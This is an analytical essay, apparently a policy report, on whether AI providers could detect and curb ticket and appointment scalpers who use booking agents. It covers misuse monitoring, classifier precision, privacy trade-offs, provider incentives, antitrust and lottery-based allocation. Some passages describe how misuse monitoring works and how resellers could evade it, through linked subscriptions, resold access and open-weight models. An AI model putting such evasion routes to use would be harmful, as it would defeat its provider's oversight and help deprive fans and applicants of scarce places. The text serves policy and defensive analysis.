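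Anthropic's system works in two stages. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be as long as a book, in a few hundred tokens (word fragments), covering what the user wanted and what happened. It then receives hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical interactions. If the rating is high enough, a staff member reads the report and, if they agree that something looks wrong, checks the cited interactions and a random sample.

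Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 percent accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98 percent complete enough. These are good results, but even a perfectly accurate summary can leave the reader unsure why somebody wanted ten tables. It would be more useful to know how often the harm ratings picked out the wrong user. Sumers and colleagues say that Anthropic measured this against human judgment, but they don't publish the result.

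The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives even though its list of harms didn't include them, so it might also detect a booking scheme without a rule written for one. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Clio, an Anthropic system from 2024, groups interactions across many users to find general patterns. It couldn't show whether a particular customer is a scalper, but a provider could use a similar tool to estimate how common bulk booking is.

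A reseller who uses ten ticket accounts through one subscription is relatively easy to find, because one customer's records contain all ten logins. If the reseller spreads the work over several subscriptions, the provider has to link them, for example through shared payment details or near-identical instructions. Anthropic has linked accounts used by companies that copy its models by training on Claude's answers. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic across its API and cloud platforms, and reports that the company detected one campaign while it was under way.

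That success may not carry over to scalping. Copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, and it threatens Anthropic's own business, so the company has good reason to spend money investigating it. Ten accounts that each buy four tickets leave far less evidence, and they may look just like the accounts of a family that shares a payment card or of ten colleagues in one office.

Identity checks make it easier to link accounts that belong to the same person. According to Okta, which sells identity software, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would verify some new accounts through the company Persona, using a government ID and a live selfie. With a check like this, a provider can hold each person to one limit across all their accounts and keep out a reseller it has already banned. It can't learn what the person intends, because a professional broker can also pass the check.

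The check also applies only to the provider's direct customers. Okta found unauthorised services that sell access to Claude at a discount, including one with 872 active users. Anthropic may know something about the accounts behind such a service, but not about the people who send the requests.

Doubtful cases should go to a human reviewer, preferably one who can get new evidence, because rereading the same bookings gives the reviewer no more information than the model had. The customer may be able to provide some. For example, a travel agent can show proof of the business, and a teacher can explain a school trip. A reseller can lie, but if the provider later discovers the lie, it can act on that without having to prove what the reseller intended at the time.

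Providers have not reported using these methods on scalpers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyber operations to scams and fraud. Scalping and mass booking aren't among them. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so the omission doesn't mean its customers never scalp.

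### Why honest customers look like scalpers

Buying two tickets to use takes the same clicks as buying two to resell. The buyer may not have decided yet, or may change plans later. Many of the resellers in Leslie and Sorensen's concert data were ordinary consumers, so even a ticket listed on StubHub doesn't prove that the buyer planned to sell it.

High volume and automation are weak evidence of a customer's purpose, because honest customers can show both. A carer may book clinic appointments for six people, each with a different name and date of birth. A disabled customer who can't easily use a mouse may have an agent make all her bookings, so her records show constant automation. Travel agents use many names and cards every day, and they often cancel because their clients do. Price researchers check thousands of offers without buying any. The Canadian journalists who used a bot to wait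 for a campsite would have looked the same to a provider as the people they were writing about.

Group organisers are a more awkward case. A father who wants forty seats together for a youth club may split the order among ten parents' accounts because the site sells only four at a time. He doesn't plan to resell them, but he may well be breaking the BOTS Act. A provider should stop him if it aims to enforce the law, but not if it cares only about profiteering.

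The difficulty varies a good deal by use. The ratings in the table are rough judgments for a provider that hosts the agent and keeps records for several weeks.

| Use | What the provider would notice | Honest customer who looks similar | How well it could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a free draw with invented names | Hundreds of names on the same form | A school that enters its pupils | Well |
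| Buying through many ticket accounts | Many logins by one subscriber | A carer or travel agent | Fairly well |
| Holding many tables and cancelling most | Repeated cancellations | A travel agent | Fairly well, if the agent also cancels them |
| Watching for cancelled appointments to resell | Constant checks, then a booking | A learner driver who wants one test | Poorly, until the bookings add up |
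| Buying a few tickets to resell | An ordinary purchase | A fan | Hardly at all |

### 881,076 fares for one ticket

An honest customer can run a very large search. *The High Cost of Infinite Search*, a June 1, 2026 article in the travel-industry publication Skift, describes a traveller named Kiruba Shankar who wanted one airline ticket. He pointed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the Etihad Airways website and collected 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range and every stopover and combination on four routes. He told Skift that he "was just a user who outsourced a job to AI".

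The figure counts fares, and one search can return many fares. If each search returned fifty, Shankar's agent made about 17,600 searches. Skift puts the normal number for a trip at ten to twenty, so the agent's total would equal the searches of roughly 900 to 1,800 ordinary travellers. A detector that relied on volume would almost certainly flag him.

A provider has to decide which harm it wants to prevent before it can count its detector's mistakes. Flagging Shankar would be a false positive if the provider were looking for scalpers, since he wanted a single seat and nothing suggests that he meant to resell it. The same flag might be correct if the aim were to find customers who burden other companies' websites. Fare searches cost money because the airline often has to check live prices and availability. Skift's newsletter cites a theoretical model in which searches by agents pushed infrastructure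 costs to between $35 and $65 per booking, more than the $25 to $30 commission on the sale.

Anthropic may also have had little evidence. Coding agents usually handle repetitive work by writing a script. If Claude Code did so here, Anthropic would have received the script and perhaps some of the results, but few of the individual searches.

### Ten million booking sessions

When abuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more honest sessions than abusive ones. As an invented example, suppose that a provider's agents run 10 million booking sessions a month, that 0.5 percent of them (50,000) are abusive, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 45,000 abusive sessions and 99,500 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are abusive, would be 31 percent.

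In general, if a share *p* of sessions is abusive, and the classifier catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

precision = *pr*/(*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same classifier, with *r* at 90 percent and *f* at 1 percent, does very differently as abuse becomes more common.

| Share of sessions that are abusive | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 31% |
| 5% | 83% |
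| 20% | 96% |

A provider would therefore do better to look for abuse in the first minutes of a popular concert sale than in ordinary restaurant bookings. It would need to know roughly how common abuse is in each, and Anthropic's published enforcement figures don't include this.

A follow-up check can remove many of the mistakes. Suppose it catches 95 percent of the abusive sessions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. Of the 45,000 abusive sessions, 42,750 remain flagged, along with 4,975 of the 99,500 honest ones. Precision rises to about 90 percent, while the share of all abuse caught falls only from 90 to 85.5 percent.

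That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful. The classifier flagged the carer because she used six names, and a follow-up check on the same session will find the same names. If half of the flagged honest sessions belong to people like her, and the follow-up wrongly confirms 60 percent of those but still 5 percent of the others, about 32,300 honest sessions would be wrongly confirmed instead of 4,975. Precision would drop from 90 percent to 57 percent. Even a human reviewer may repeat the error after reading a summary that describes the session as suspicious. The follow-up would be more independent if it used other evidence, such as the customer's explanation or a complaint from the ticket site.

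Judging accounts instead of sessions also helps. Suppose each honest customer has five booking sessions a month and each reseller has a hundred, so the example contains 1.99 million honest accounts and 500 abusive ones. If the provider acts only on accounts with at least three flagged sessions, and mistakes fall on honest sessions at random, it will wrongly act on about 20 honest accounts and catch nearly all the resellers. Precision is then about 96 percent.

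The classifier's mistakes aren't random, though. If one honest account in a thousand belongs to a carer, travel agent or organiser whose normal bookings repeatedly trigger the classifier, that adds 1,990 wrongly flagged accounts, and precision falls to 20 percent. Counting flags over a longer period won't help, because these customers will keep making the same kinds of bookings.

But the provider would then have to examine only about 2,500 accounts instead of 144,500 sessions. At ten minutes each, staff would need about 420 hours for the accounts, compared with 24,000 for the sessions. The provider could therefore have people review every flagged account before it punished anyone, and keep a record of the accounts it had cleared.

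### What to do with a suspicion

A provider needs less confidence to warn a customer than to terminate their access. Anthropic reserves the right to do either, or to throttle, limit or suspend access. It can also act during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can add instructions that change how Claude responds. A similar instruction could make an agent stop and ask before logging in to a fifth ticket account.

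When a provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, asking for confirmation usually does the least harm. If a question delayed each of the 99,500 honest sessions in the example by 20 seconds, customers would lose about 550 hours in total. If the provider instead suspended an account for three days over each session, they would lose more than 800 years of access. A question won't deter a determined reseller, but it does stop an agent from opening extra accounts without the customer's knowledge. It does more harm when the customer is asleep, because an agent that waits until morning for an answer will lose the campsite.

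Slowing an agent down reduces the load on the site it checks and makes little difference to someone comparing hotels. If the provider limited checks to one every ten minutes, a learner driver could still look for cancelled driving tests 144 times a day. But when stadium tickets sell out in two minutes, a ten-minute delay has the same effect as refusing the request.

With a cap on quantity, the provider doesn't have to guess anyone's purpose. It could, for example, let each subscriber use three accounts per ticket site per day. Most people would never need more, but carers and travel agents would, so they would need a way to apply for a higher limit. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does something similar in computer security, where people with legitimate work can apply for adjusted safeguards. A cap wouldn't stop a reseller who stays below it, but that reseller would do much less damage.

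A warning is useful when the customer may not know the rule, as with the father who borrowed ten parents' accounts. It worries an innocent customer a little and perhaps leads them to email support. It also gives the provider better evidence if the pattern continues.

Providers should suspend an account only as a last resort, after a person has reviewed it. The customer may lose a tool they use for work over a five-minute booking. If the account belongs to a software firm, suspending it cuts off everyone who uses the firm's product because of one reseller. The culprit may not be a customer at all, since Anthropic has found misuse by people who had stolen a business's credentials.

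Providers already suspend accounts on a large scale for other reasons. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals upheld | 1,700 | 42,000 |
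| Share of appeals upheld | 3% | 11% |

Anthropic used the same categories in both periods but didn't break down bans by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many, if any, involved bookings. The rise in successful appeals could mean that the company made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

We also can't calculate an error rate from these figures, because only about 3.5 percent of the accounts banned in 2026 led to an appeal. If every ban without an appeal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4 percent of those it banned. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as those with one, it wrongly banned 1.2 million. The real number is probably closer to the lower figure, because people who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, but some honest customers surely signed up with another company instead of appealing.

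The table omits mistakes that fall short of a ban. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, users complained that its new policy classifier blocked harmless requests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. We can't tell from complaints how often this happened, but they show that a classifier can annoy legitimate customers even when no one is suspended. Anthropic now tells customers that a blocked response doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules.

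An appeal can restore a banned customer's account, but it can't recover a concert ticket they missed. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and the company replies as soon as it can. That may be soon enough for someone who wants to keep using Claude, but not for someone whose agent was in a queue when the ban arrived. For bookings, asking the customer a quick question before banning them is more useful than carefully reviewing the ban the following week.

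Appeals also require evidence. Under OpenAI's new form of zero retention, OpenAI doesn't have the relevant records, so a customer who wants to contest a decision can choose to share them. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and social media platforms out of court. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content the centre needed. An independent appeal against a scalping ban would fail in the same way unless the provider had kept records of the relevant sessions and was willing to share them.

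### What closer monitoring would cost

Bookings contain a lot of private information. A clinic may ask for symptoms, a consulate for nationality and family members, and a summer camp for a child's name and the dates when the parents will be away. In the example with 10 million sessions, the provider has to examine 9.95 million honest ones to find the 50,000 that aren't. Carers' sessions also expose information about the people they care for, who never signed up with the provider.

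Most of this examination would be automatic, and providers limit what their staff can read. Anthropic gives staff no default access to stored traffic from its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation in limited circumstances, for instance when an automated system has flagged it, and the company records every access in a log that reviewers can't change. It deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires otherwise. These protections are sensible, but they are weakest for honest customers whom the classifier flags by mistake, because staff may read their sessions and the company may keep them for longer.

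Governments can ask for stored data too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 620 for other user data in the first half of 2026. Those numbers are small for a company with so many users, but a provider that kept records of every visa booking to find resellers would have more to hand over than one that didn't.

Anthropic justified its 30-day rule by citing the danger of espionage and data extortion, and many business customers still found the rule difficult to accept. Stopping people from hoarding restaurant tables is a much weaker reason to store conversations. The case for monitoring is stronger where a provider already keeps the data, because adding another classifier is less intrusive than creating a new archive. Even so, customers who accepted monitoring for cyberattacks may not have expected it to cover their restaurant bookings.

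Some checks need very little data. A provider that hosts an agent could count how many different ticket accounts each subscriber uses in a day and delete the count at midnight, without storing any pages or names. The count would reveal a reseller who uses ten accounts on the morning of a sale, but it would also pick up a carer who uses six accounts belonging to clients.

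## What do providers gain or lose by acting?

A provider that polices scalping pays for enforcement and loses the fees scalpers would have paid it. Most of the benefit goes to fans, diners and ticket sites, who pay the provider nothing. The provider may also face less legal risk, have better relations with merchants and see less load on its computers.

### The cost of policing

The invented provider described earlier has 500 resellers among its customers and flags about 2,500 accounts a month. At $50 an hour, the 420 hours of review cost $21,000. If each reseller pays $200 a month, banning them all loses the provider $100,000 in monthly revenue. If reviewers also mistakenly ban a tenth of the 2,010 honest customers they examine, and each pays $20 a month, the provider loses about $4,000 more a month and has about 200 angry people to deal with.

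The $100,000 is revenue, not profit. A reseller who pays for each task normally adds to the provider's profit. But a reseller who runs agents all night on a flat monthly subscription may cost more to serve than the subscription brings in, in which case a ban saves the provider money.

Large providers probably have little scalping revenue to lose. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed and cost of agents that operate a computer, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $0.71 a task at its highest-scoring setting. If the broker REPS had used such agents to buy its alleged 18.5 million tickets, four at a time, it would have paid about $3.3 million for them over nearly five years, compared with the $1.3 billion it allegedly spent on tickets. The test used ordinary desktop tasks, and this estimate leaves out failed attempts and hours of waiting, but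 even ten times as much would be a small account for a large AI company.

### Legal risk and reputation

The legal risk is also small at present, except perhaps for a provider that keeps running a hosted agent after learning that the customer is breaking the law.

The FTC is already investigating the two best-known providers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, but neither report mentions scalping. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

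Anthropic has warned that the regulator's investigation could lead to significant expense and changes in the design of its models. The FTC can also examine whether a company has misled its users, so a provider that publishes a ban on circumvention but never enforces it takes some risk. The provider could reduce that risk by enforcing the ban, or more cheaply by rewriting it to promise less.

AI providers have so far avoided the bad publicity. When Garth Brooks and RAYE blamed bots for their troubled ticket sales, neither named an AI company, and fans complained to the artists and ticket sites. If an artist could show that one provider's agents had bought the front-row seats, that provider would have a much stronger reason to act, but most of the evidence would be in its own records.

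### The April 2026 restrictions

Anthropic restricted agents firmly when it was paying for their use. On April 4, 2026, it stopped subscribers from using their Pro and Max plans to run third-party agent tools, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). It began with OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that can run an agent day and night. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic had to manage its computing capacity.

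Customers could keep using the tools if they paid by usage. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* notes that charging by usage gave Anthropic tighter control over prices, margins and capacity.

The size of the cost is uncertain. The Next Web puts a full day of one OpenClaw agent at $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges, against $200 a month for a Max plan, but gives no source. At that rate, a subscriber could have used at least $30,000 of computing a month at API prices, which the plan's limits would surely have prevented. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* more plausibly reports that a $20 plan could run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API. API charges include a margin, so Anthropic's own cost was lower than either figure.

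In May, Anthropic said it would lift the restriction on outside tools but charge their use to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that customers replied angrily, some saying they were moving to OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI offered new business customers two free months. Anthropic paused the credit plan on June 15, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. An October update added API credits to some plans but did not change that arrangement.

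Anthropic therefore had the technical means to restrict agents and was willing to annoy paying customers, at least for about ten weeks. Its rule was easy to apply because it blocked a class of software and didn't require proof of what any customer intended. As a result, people with harmless agents lost access along with the heaviest users.

A scalper may pay the full computing bill while harming the ticket site and fans. That harm wouldn't show up in Anthropic's accounts or capacity figures. This may help explain why providers publish nothing about enforcement against scalpers, although scalping is also much harder to measure than computing use. Anthropic does act against fraud and cyberattacks, which also mostly harm people who aren't its customers, but those carry greater legal and reputational risks.

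The remedy in April was metered billing, which would affect some kinds of automated booking more than others. The Next Web cites estimates of $0.50 to $2 per task. A broker who makes over $200 on a seat would hardly notice the charge. A learner driver whose agent checked for cancelled tests every minute would pay $720 a day if each check counted as a task at the lower price, and would soon check less often. Metered billing therefore reduces the number of requests that booking sites have to answer, but does little to stop anyone from buying forty seats.

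Anthropic may have had motives besides capacity. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI in February, and he accused Anthropic of copying features and then locking out open source. One episode with several possible motives can't show how Anthropic would treat scalpers, but it weakens any claim that restricting agents is impractical.

### Ticket companies as partners

Some of the third parties harmed by bots are also providers' business partners. StubHub (2025) announced an app inside ChatGPT on December 22, 2025, with a supporting statement from OpenAI's head of ChatGPT. SeatGeek's ChatGPT app followed on March 31, 2026, and StubHub launched on Claude on April 23, according to *Machine shall talk to machine*, a ticketing consultant's blog post (Chambers, 2026).

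Ticketmaster joined ChatGPT in April (Music Business Worldwide, *Ticketmaster launches app within ChatGPT, bringing event discovery to OpenAI’s chatbot*) and added a Claude connector in July (RouteNote). Google's August 12 announcement, *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* (Lowe, 2026), lists Ticketmaster among the new services for its Gemini assistant.

| Ticket company | Assistants | Part in resale |
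|---|---|---|
| StubHub | ChatGPT, Claude | Runs a resale market |
| SeatGeek | ChatGPT | Runs a resale market and supplies box-office software |
| Ticketmaster | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Sells original tickets and earns fees on resale |

These apps help people find tickets but leave the purchase to the ticket company's site. Anthropic's *StubHub* page lists tools for searching events, fetching listings and highlighting a listing, but none for buying. Ticketmaster says Gemini users arrive at its site with seats already selected. A scalper would gain little from such an app and would instead need an agent that operates a browser. The ticket company has much less control over that kind of agent.

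Ticketmaster has good reasons to keep outside bots away from its sales. Houghton (2026), in *Live Music Industry News*, reports that the company has hired its first senior vice president of data science, whose team's work will include fraud detection and bot mitigation. If OpenAI or Google wants Ticketmaster's live prices and seat maps, Ticketmaster could ask for help with those bots in return.

StubHub would get fewer tickets from brokers if Anthropic stopped them from buying through Claude. It describes itself as a "leading global secondary ticketing marketplace", and brokers supply part of what it sells. StubHub also has an interest in honest listings, but it has much less interest than Ticketmaster in an orderly first sale. SeatGeek would gain in first sales and lose in resale, and Ticketmaster also has mixed motives because it earns fees on resale.

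StubHub's two announcements and Ticketmaster's announcement about Gemini mention no commission for the provider and no promise to block bots. Providers can earn money from advertising, however. Ticketmaster's site confirms that the company is taking part in OpenAI's test of sponsored placements in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that the ads do not change ChatGPT's answers, but it leaves open whether advertisers could influence the rules on agents.

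Pressure from merchants would also protect some sites better than others. OpenTable, which books restaurant tables, is joining Gemini in Britain and could complain to Google about customers who hold fifty tables. A consulate or a municipal swimming pool has less influence because it has no advertising budget and little data that a provider wants, even though objections to selling scarce places are strongest for public services.

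### Two providers and one group of resellers

Providers also have to consider what their rivals will do. Suppose two providers compete for a group of abusive customers worth 20. If both tolerate abuse, they share these customers equally. A provider that polices abuse spends 2 and loses its share of these customers to the other provider, if the other tolerates abuse. A provider that tolerates abuse faces an expected penalty of *L*, which combines fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. The table shows the payoff to one provider, using these invented numbers.

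| This provider | The other tolerates | The other polices |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates | 10 − *L* | 20 − *L* |
| Polices | −2 | −2 |

When the penalty *L* is below 12, each provider does better by tolerating, whatever the other does, so both tolerate. At a penalty of 5, for example, each makes 5 instead of losing 2.

When the penalty *L* is between 12 and 22, a provider with half the abusive customers would do better to police, but a provider with all of them would do better to accept the penalty. So one provider polices and the abusive customers move to the other. At a penalty of 17, the provider that polices loses 2, the other makes 3, and there is as much abuse as before. If the providers choose at the same time without knowing each other's plans, neither can do better than to police with probability (*L* − 12)/10 when the other does the same. At a penalty of 17, that probability is one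 half, so the abuse stops only a quarter of the time, when both police.

Above 22, even the whole group isn't worth the penalty, and both police.

With customers worth *V* and policing costs of *c*, the two thresholds are *V*/2 + *c* and *V* + *c*. Better detection software would lower them only a little, because even free policing would reduce them from 12 and 22 to 10 and 20. If the customers were worth 2 instead of 20, the thresholds would be 3 and 4, and a modest risk of bad publicity might be enough to reach them. The REPS calculation suggests that revenue from scalpers may be that small. More competitors would not lower the upper threshold, because a single tolerant provider could still attract all of these customers.

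The outcome also depends on how the penalty is designed. The penalty *L* is the same here whether a provider serves half the abusers or all of them, which suits a public scandal. A regulator could instead fine the provider for each illegal purchase, so that serving all the abusers costs *P* and serving half costs *P*/2. Both providers then tolerate abuse when *P* is below 22 and police it when *P* is above 24. Between those values, each does whatever the other does. At no value of *P* does one provider police abuse while the other takes its customers.

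An industry code doesn't solve the problem by itself. At a penalty of 5, both providers would be worse off if they signed and obeyed it. At a penalty of 17, the tolerant provider would go from a profit of 3 to a loss of 2, and a signatory that secretly went back to tolerating abuse would gain 5. A code could work if providers lost enough by breaking it, for instance if Ticketmaster withdrew its data from those that failed an audit.

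A legal duty could raise *L* above 22 for every provider it covered. The fine needed would depend on the chance of getting caught. If a regulator detects one violation in ten, it has to fine a provider 220 for each one it detects to produce an expected penalty of 22. A foreign provider beyond the regulator's reach could still take the customers that covered providers turned away.

American antitrust law generally lets each provider choose its own customers but restricts agreements among competitors. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copied designs. The Court held that the boycott would not have been justified even if copying had been a civil wrong in every state. An agreement among AI providers not to serve ticket resellers would look worryingly similar, particularly because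 resale is often legal.

Courts allow some joint rules. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal. It reserved that treatment for groups with market power or exclusive control of something essential to competition, and a handful of leading AI companies might fit that description. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers that exchanged technical signs of ticket bots would therefore face less antitrust risk than providers that exchanged a list of people to ban, as long as each decided for itself whom to ban. If a law required policing, providers would not need to agree on it.

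### Where blocked customers go

The game assumes that every blocked customer moves to the other provider, but some would instead use an open-weight model, go back to an ordinary script or give up.

Open-weight models are now good enough for many of these tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long. OSWorld is a standard test of computer use, and the best models now beat people on it. Open-weight models exceed 80 percent on OSWorld, but the best of them scored 55.1 percent on a harder version, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026).

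Small models that run on an ordinary desktop are less reliable. Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026), in *WebChallenger*, built a web agent from two of them without further training. It completed 51 percent of 300 tasks on 136 real websites, at about three cents a task. The agent first explores each site and saves a map of its pages, which would suit someone who checks the same swimming pool's booking site every day. Hwang and colleagues mention fake accounts as a possible misuse. The gap was much larger in *MyPCBench* (2026), which tested personal errands that often spread across several apps. A small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 35B, completed only 7.6 percent of them perfectly. Booking a table is simpler than most of those errands.

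A blocked customer would often do better to switch to another closed provider than to download an open-weight model, even though open-weight models can cost far less per attempt. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents for construction finance, ran 200 attempts at an average of 0.4 to 1.5 cents each on open-weight models. The same amount of text would cost about 6 to 29 cents per attempt at Claude's list prices. But Aggarwal and colleagues counted the cost of finishing a task and found no open-weight model that gave the best result for the money, because some closed models are cheap too. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6 percent at $0.11 a task.

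Customers can use open-weight models without their own hardware through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In July 2026, open-weight models from five Chinese companies held the top five places there by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenClaw already works with models from several companies, so its users may only need to change a setting to switch. After the April restrictions, some of them looked into running models locally, but nobody has published a count of how many left Claude.

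A professional broker with a working script would lose almost nothing by giving up agents at a stadium ticket sale, because agents are slow. In the speed tests, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 90 seconds per desktop task, even at low reasoning effort.

In other fields, enforcement rarely moves all the abuse elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26 percent of their observations, and in 27 percent crime also fell in places or at times that the measure didn't cover. Displacement may be easier with AI models, though, because someone who loses access can open another account in minutes, while a burglar stopped by a better lock has to find another house.

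A closer comparison is with booters, websites that let amateurs pay a few tens of dollars a month to overload other sites with traffic. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) found that closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. An FBI operation against many of them in December 2018 cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. The operation included arrests, which no AI company can make, but the longer drop in attacks after many suppliers were closed is consistent with the two-provider game.

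The share of abuse that a block stops also depends on which resellers give up. Suppose 700 amateur resellers each use agents to make one purchase a month, and 300 professionals each use them to make ten. If a block stops 60 percent of the amateurs and 5 percent of the professionals, it stops about 44 percent of the resellers but only about 15 percent of the purchases. A block should have a larger effect on free registrations and small booking sites, because amateurs make up more of the demand and scripts are less useful there.

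## Could ticket sellers, public services or payment networks do it better?

Scalpers make money when a ticket or appointment costs less than someone else would pay for it and they can get it first. Model providers control neither condition. The ticket seller or public office decides the price, how people apply and whether bookings can be transferred, so it can make scalping unprofitable without identifying the scalpers.

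### Drawing lots for appointments

About a decade ago, German consulates in the Middle East noticed that visa appointments disappeared almost as soon as they went online, yet many of the people who had booked never turned up. Scalpers were booking the free slots and selling them for up to $500. The German Foreign Office asked a group of economists for help. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) explains how the scheme worked even though the consulates checked identities. Scalpers filled the calendar with invented names. When they found a customer, they cancelled a fake booking and instantly rebooked the slot in the customer's name, so the booking matched the passport.

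The Foreign Office tried adding slots, delaying the return of cancelled ones, allocating some by email and hiring private firms, but none of this got rid of the scalpers. Delaying cancelled slots helps little because software will still detect a reopened slot before a person does.

The economists propose instead collecting applications for a fixed period, such as a day, and then drawing lots. Each person may apply once, and any cancelled slot goes into the next draw. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 slots. Each has a 20 percent chance whether they apply themselves or pay a scalper to do it, so there is no reason to pay. If the scalper adds 900 invented names, everyone's chance falls to 2 percent, including the customer's. The scalper will win most of the slots but can't sell them, because they are in invented names and cancelling them would only put them into the next draw.

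The system needs both the draw and the identity check. If the fastest applicant still won, people would hire scalpers to book for them in their real names, much as a family might use an agent to watch for a campsite. If nobody checked names, a scalper could enter the draw many times and sell the winning entries.

A draw also makes constant checking pointless. The hundred families whose agents check for a campsite every second would each need to send only one application a day, and a family without an agent would have the same chance as the others.

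A draw makes honest applicants wait for the result, and those who lose have to try again. A plain draw also gives a tourist the same chance as someone whose parent is dying. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra lottery tickets to people with urgent needs or long waits, but staff would then have to check claims of urgency. If someone cancels in the evening, the appointment time may pass before the next draw, so the office could keep a reserve list from the previous draw to fill the slot.

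### The experiment in Berlin

Hakimov and colleagues tested both systems on 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin. The participants played 40 rounds in 40 groups, each with one scalper and five appointment seekers. Every round offered four slots, and either three or all five of the seekers needed one. A slot was worth 50 to 100 points to a seeker, at two cents a point. The scalper could stay out or pay 150 points to enter, set a price and try to book slots. The seekers saw the price and chose whether to buy from the scalper or apply directly.

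The groups played each combination of system and demand in two blocks of five rounds. The table gives averages for the second block, when everyone had some experience. The scalpers' average profits count those who stayed out as earning zero. In some rounds only four of five seekers could get a slot, so the economists scaled up the payoffs in those rounds to make them comparable with the others.

| System | Seekers for four slots | Scalpers who entered | Scalper's profit, in points | Seeker's payoff, in points |
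|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20.3 | 55 |
| Draw | 5 | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Draw | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

Scalping was profitable only when slots were scarce and allocated first come, first served. In the rounds where five seekers competed and a draw allocated the slots, scalpers entered 137 times in total and made a profit twice, of 15 points each time. Some seekers also refused to deal with scalpers. In the first come, first served rounds with five seekers, seekers turned down about a quarter of the offers that would have left them better off.

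When slots were scarce, first come, first served and the draw both filled about 90 percent of them. Scalping moved slots only slightly towards the people who valued them most. If the five seekers are ranked from 1 (highest value) to 5, four chosen at random have an average rank of 3. In rounds when all four slots went to seekers, the average rank was 2.88 with first come, first served and 3.01 with the draw.

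We can also add up everyone's gains, as in the earlier test for waste. With five seekers, each group gained a total of about 171 points a round under first come, first served and about 253 under the draw. The scalpers' entry costs account for the whole difference, averaging about 118 points a round under first come, first served and 31 under the draw. But the experimenters chose the entry cost, so we can't infer from this result how much real scalpers waste.

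Cheap agents could weaken the draw by helping a scalper threaten to flood it with fake applications unless somebody pays. In the online appendix to the published version, Hakimov and colleagues show that, when slots are scarce, a scalper can't profit from this threat if entering the market costs more than 0.55 times the highest value any seeker places on a slot. If that value is $300, the threshold is $165, and a scalper with a cheap agent might operate for less. In the model, even a very small deposit, lost on each fake application that wins, solves the problem because flooding then costs money and brings in none.

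The French policy institute IPP (2021) proposed the same system for foreigners' appointments at prefectures, the government offices that issue residence permits. However, none of this evidence comes from a field trial, and real scalpers have more time to find weaknesses than students do in a 100-minute session.

### Deposits, auctions and named tickets

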